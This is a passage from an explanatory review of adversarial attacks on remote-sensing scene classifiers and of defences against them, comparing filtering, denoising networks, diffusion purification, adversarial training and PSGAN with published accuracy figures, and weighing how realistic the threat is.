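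FogFool's advantage is clearest under TVM. On DenseNet121, it still succeeded in 68.3% of cases, compared with 23.8% for PGD and 22.8% for AutoAttack. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the fog's smooth, low-frequency structure, which is plausible because TVM mainly removes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. But the fog also lowers the scene's contrast, and TVM flattens faint detail first, so some of the errors may come from smoothing a low-contrast image. Running unoptimised fog through the same TVM step would show how many.

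### Denoising networks

A fixed filter treats every image alike. An owner can instead train a network to remove perturbations. In 2022, Xu, Yu and Ghamisi, in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, trained a denoiser $T$ on pairs of unaltered images $x$ and I-FGSM versions $x_{adv}$. In outline, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\|T(x_{adv})-x\|_1+\lambda\,\|\Phi_f(T(x_{adv}))-\Phi_f(x)\|_2+\|p(T(x_{adv}))-p(x)\|_2,$$

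where $\Phi_f$ and $p$ are the internal features and class probabilities of a ResNet18 with frozen weights. The last two terms matter because a denoised image can look right to a person and still contain enough of the perturbation to mislead a classifier.

They tested it on UAE-RS, the public set of transferred Mixcut-Attack images. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the fifteen networks other than ResNet18, the surrogate used to generate the images. HiNet is a general image-restoration network that they trained on the same I-FGSM images.

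| Preprocessing | UC Merced | AID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 14.6 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 38.8 | 23.1 |
| Downsampling by half | 42.6 | 26.2 |
| HiNet | 57.2 | 47.6 |
| Task-guided denoiser | 68.7 | 61.0 |

Even strong JPEG compression recovers only about ten percentage points of accuracy, and simple downsampling recovers slightly more. The task-guided denoiser recovers far more, though, for comparison, these networks typically classify over 90% of unaltered images correctly. The denoiser does little for ResNet18, whose accuracy rises only from 2.95% to 9.90% on UC Merced and from 1.28% to 24.22% on AID. The remaining perturbation is evidently still enough to fool ResNet18, the network used to generate it.

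The denoiser never saw Mixcut-Attack in training, so this tests it on an unseen transfer attack. The test is fairly easy, however, because the I-FGSM images had the same nominal strength and number of steps as the attack, and the denoiser's guiding classifier had the same architecture as the attacker's surrogate. Xu and colleagues report neither accuracy on unaltered images after denoising nor a test in which the attacker knows about the denoiser.

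Yu and colleagues (2023) avoid training on any particular attack. Their method, UAD-RS, uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover images from added noise, and trains it only on unaltered images. The defence first mixes the incoming image with random noise $n$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,n,$$

and the diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$ and pixel values between −1 and 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 13 out of 255, similar in size to the budgets of many attacks. More noise hides the perturbation better but also hides details that separate one class from another, so the method selects a noise level automatically. Yu and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier purification methods across seven attacks, including Mixcut-Attack.

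In *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing*, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) tested defences that change the network's training instead of its input, and their results give some idea of the drawbacks.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst perturbed version of each image that an attack can find:

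$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J(\theta,x+r,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training runs FGSM or PGD on the current network, then updates the weights on the resulting images, often together with the originals. Ten-step PGD needs ten extra gradient computations for every weight update. *Reconstruction-Assisted and Distance-Optimized Adversarial Training* adapts this method to scene classification and argues that the shortage of labelled scenes makes networks overfit, which may leave them more vulnerable.

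Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues trained segmentation networks to mark buildings, using FGSM with a maximum change of 2 out of 255. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true buildings overlap divided by the total area they cover. All the networks in the table were trained on AIRS, an aerial dataset, and the ISPRS columns show their results on images from another place. The figures are percentages.

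| Training | AIRS, original | AIRS, FGSM | ISPRS, original | ISPRS, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 | 63 | 58 | 44 |
| Adversarial | 72 | 68 | 62 | 54 |
| Ordinary, with two more datasets | 85 | 77 | 80 | 69 |

Adversarial training lowered performance by two points on unaltered AIRS images and raised it by five under attack. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues conclude that extra data doesn't protect against attacks, because attacks still lower IoU by about ten points. But under attack, the network trained with extra data is more accurate than the adversarially trained one, by nine points on AIRS and fifteen on ISPRS. An owner who cares about final accuracy might reasonably buy more images before trying adversarial training.

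The evidence for the defence is clearer in their object-detection tests, where they penalised the network's sensitivity to small input changes instead of retraining on attacked images. With a VGG backbone, this raised the detection score under FGSM on ISPRS from 66 to 74, compared with 64 when they used extra data. Scores on unaltered images mostly changed by no more than four points, though one ResNet detector fell from 60 to 49.

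These losses were measured for segmentation and detection, so they give only a rough idea of what a scene classifier would lose. The attack was also the weakest standard one, with full access to the network. Neither experiment used a transferred perturbation, and the segmentation defence was tested against the same attack used in its training. Xu et al. and Yu et al. both warn that adversarial training protects poorly against new attacks. Results for the 2026 frequency-based attack described earlier partly support this warning, since its transfer often improved most against adversarially trained victims.

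### The perturbation-seeking GAN

*Perturbation-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) tries to cover attacks that the trainer can't anticipate. The method, PSGAN, trains the scene classifier on unaltered images, adversarial images and a third group that a GAN produces during training. The generator models the perturbations rather than the scenes. In outline, the method takes an adversarial image, scales a generated perturbation $G$ and subtracts it:

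$$x_{rec}=x_{adv}-\rho\,G .$$

If $G$ matched the perturbation exactly and $\rho$ were 1, the result would be the original image. In practice the match is imperfect and leaves a new pattern of small errors. PSGAN treats these errors as samples of unknown attacks and trains the classifier to label the reconstructed images correctly. The factor $\rho$, the "seeking radius", balances the variety of the reconstructed images against the difficulty of training.

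The abstract reports good results on three scene-classification benchmarks against known and unknown attacks. It gives no accuracy figure for unaltered images and does not mention an attacker who knows the defence. The unknown attacks were not necessarily transferred from a surrogate. Yu and colleagues list PSGAN among earlier defences that, they argue, are typically trained against specific attacks and can fail against a wider range.

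More recent work has moved towards defences that need either no attacked images or no retraining. *Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* cleans both the pixels and the classifier's features, because traces of an attack left in the pixels can grow as they pass through the network. Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust representation learning based on deep mutual information for scene classification*, justify their defence partly by the risk to disaster management, though whether that risk is realistic is disputed.

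### Who could alter the image

Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks are "not a real threat in most remote sensing applications", because most applications, such as land-cover mapping, are neither real-time nor safety-critical, unlike driving a car, and because an attacker would have to make very large changes on the ground. If they are right, adversarial training needs another justification, and they found none in their experiments.

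The 2018 patch study supports the point about physical changes, since its most effective patch was 50 metres wide even though the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. A mapping agency that updates a land-cover map once a year also has time to notice an implausible change, such as from forest to airport, and check another image of the same place.

But the argument about large physical changes doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the file. Sun and colleagues place the tampering between image acquisition and processing, for example during communication. Nearly all the attacks in this literature, including the simulated clouds and fog, need that kind of access, which Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues do not discuss.

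Xu and colleagues take the opposite view of the stakes and call most remote-sensing tasks "highly safety-critical". Peng and colleagues describe attackers who fabricate environmental disasters to mislead rescuers, or hide military forces and infrastructure. Neither paper gives an example of such an attack on a working system, and neither side has tested its view of the stakes.

In the military scenario, the attacker is motivated but would have difficulty getting at the images. Armed forces that rely on their own satellites can encrypt and authenticate the link, and an enemy who broke into it could delete images or replace them with old ones instead of perturbing them. Hiding a few vehicles is also more an attack on an object detector than on a scene classifier. For an enemy without access to the files, camouflage on the ground is the more obvious choice.

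Disaster response is a more plausible case. Responders may have to act within hours, so someone is less likely to catch an error in time, and they may accept images from commercial suppliers, volunteers or drone operators whom they can't vet. A supplier can alter an image before delivery without breaking into any system. But a false label does harm only if responders act on it without looking at the picture or comparing it with reports from the ground.

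Which protection helps also depends on where the attacker gets access. A digital signature applied when the image leaves the sensor or ground station exposes any later edit, however small, without reducing classification accuracy. It does not protect against a dishonest supplier who signs an already altered image. Legitimate processing such as recompression also invalidates the signature, so a trusted party has to sign the new version. For images from a dishonest supplier, the owner has to rely on the defences above or on a second image from an independent source.
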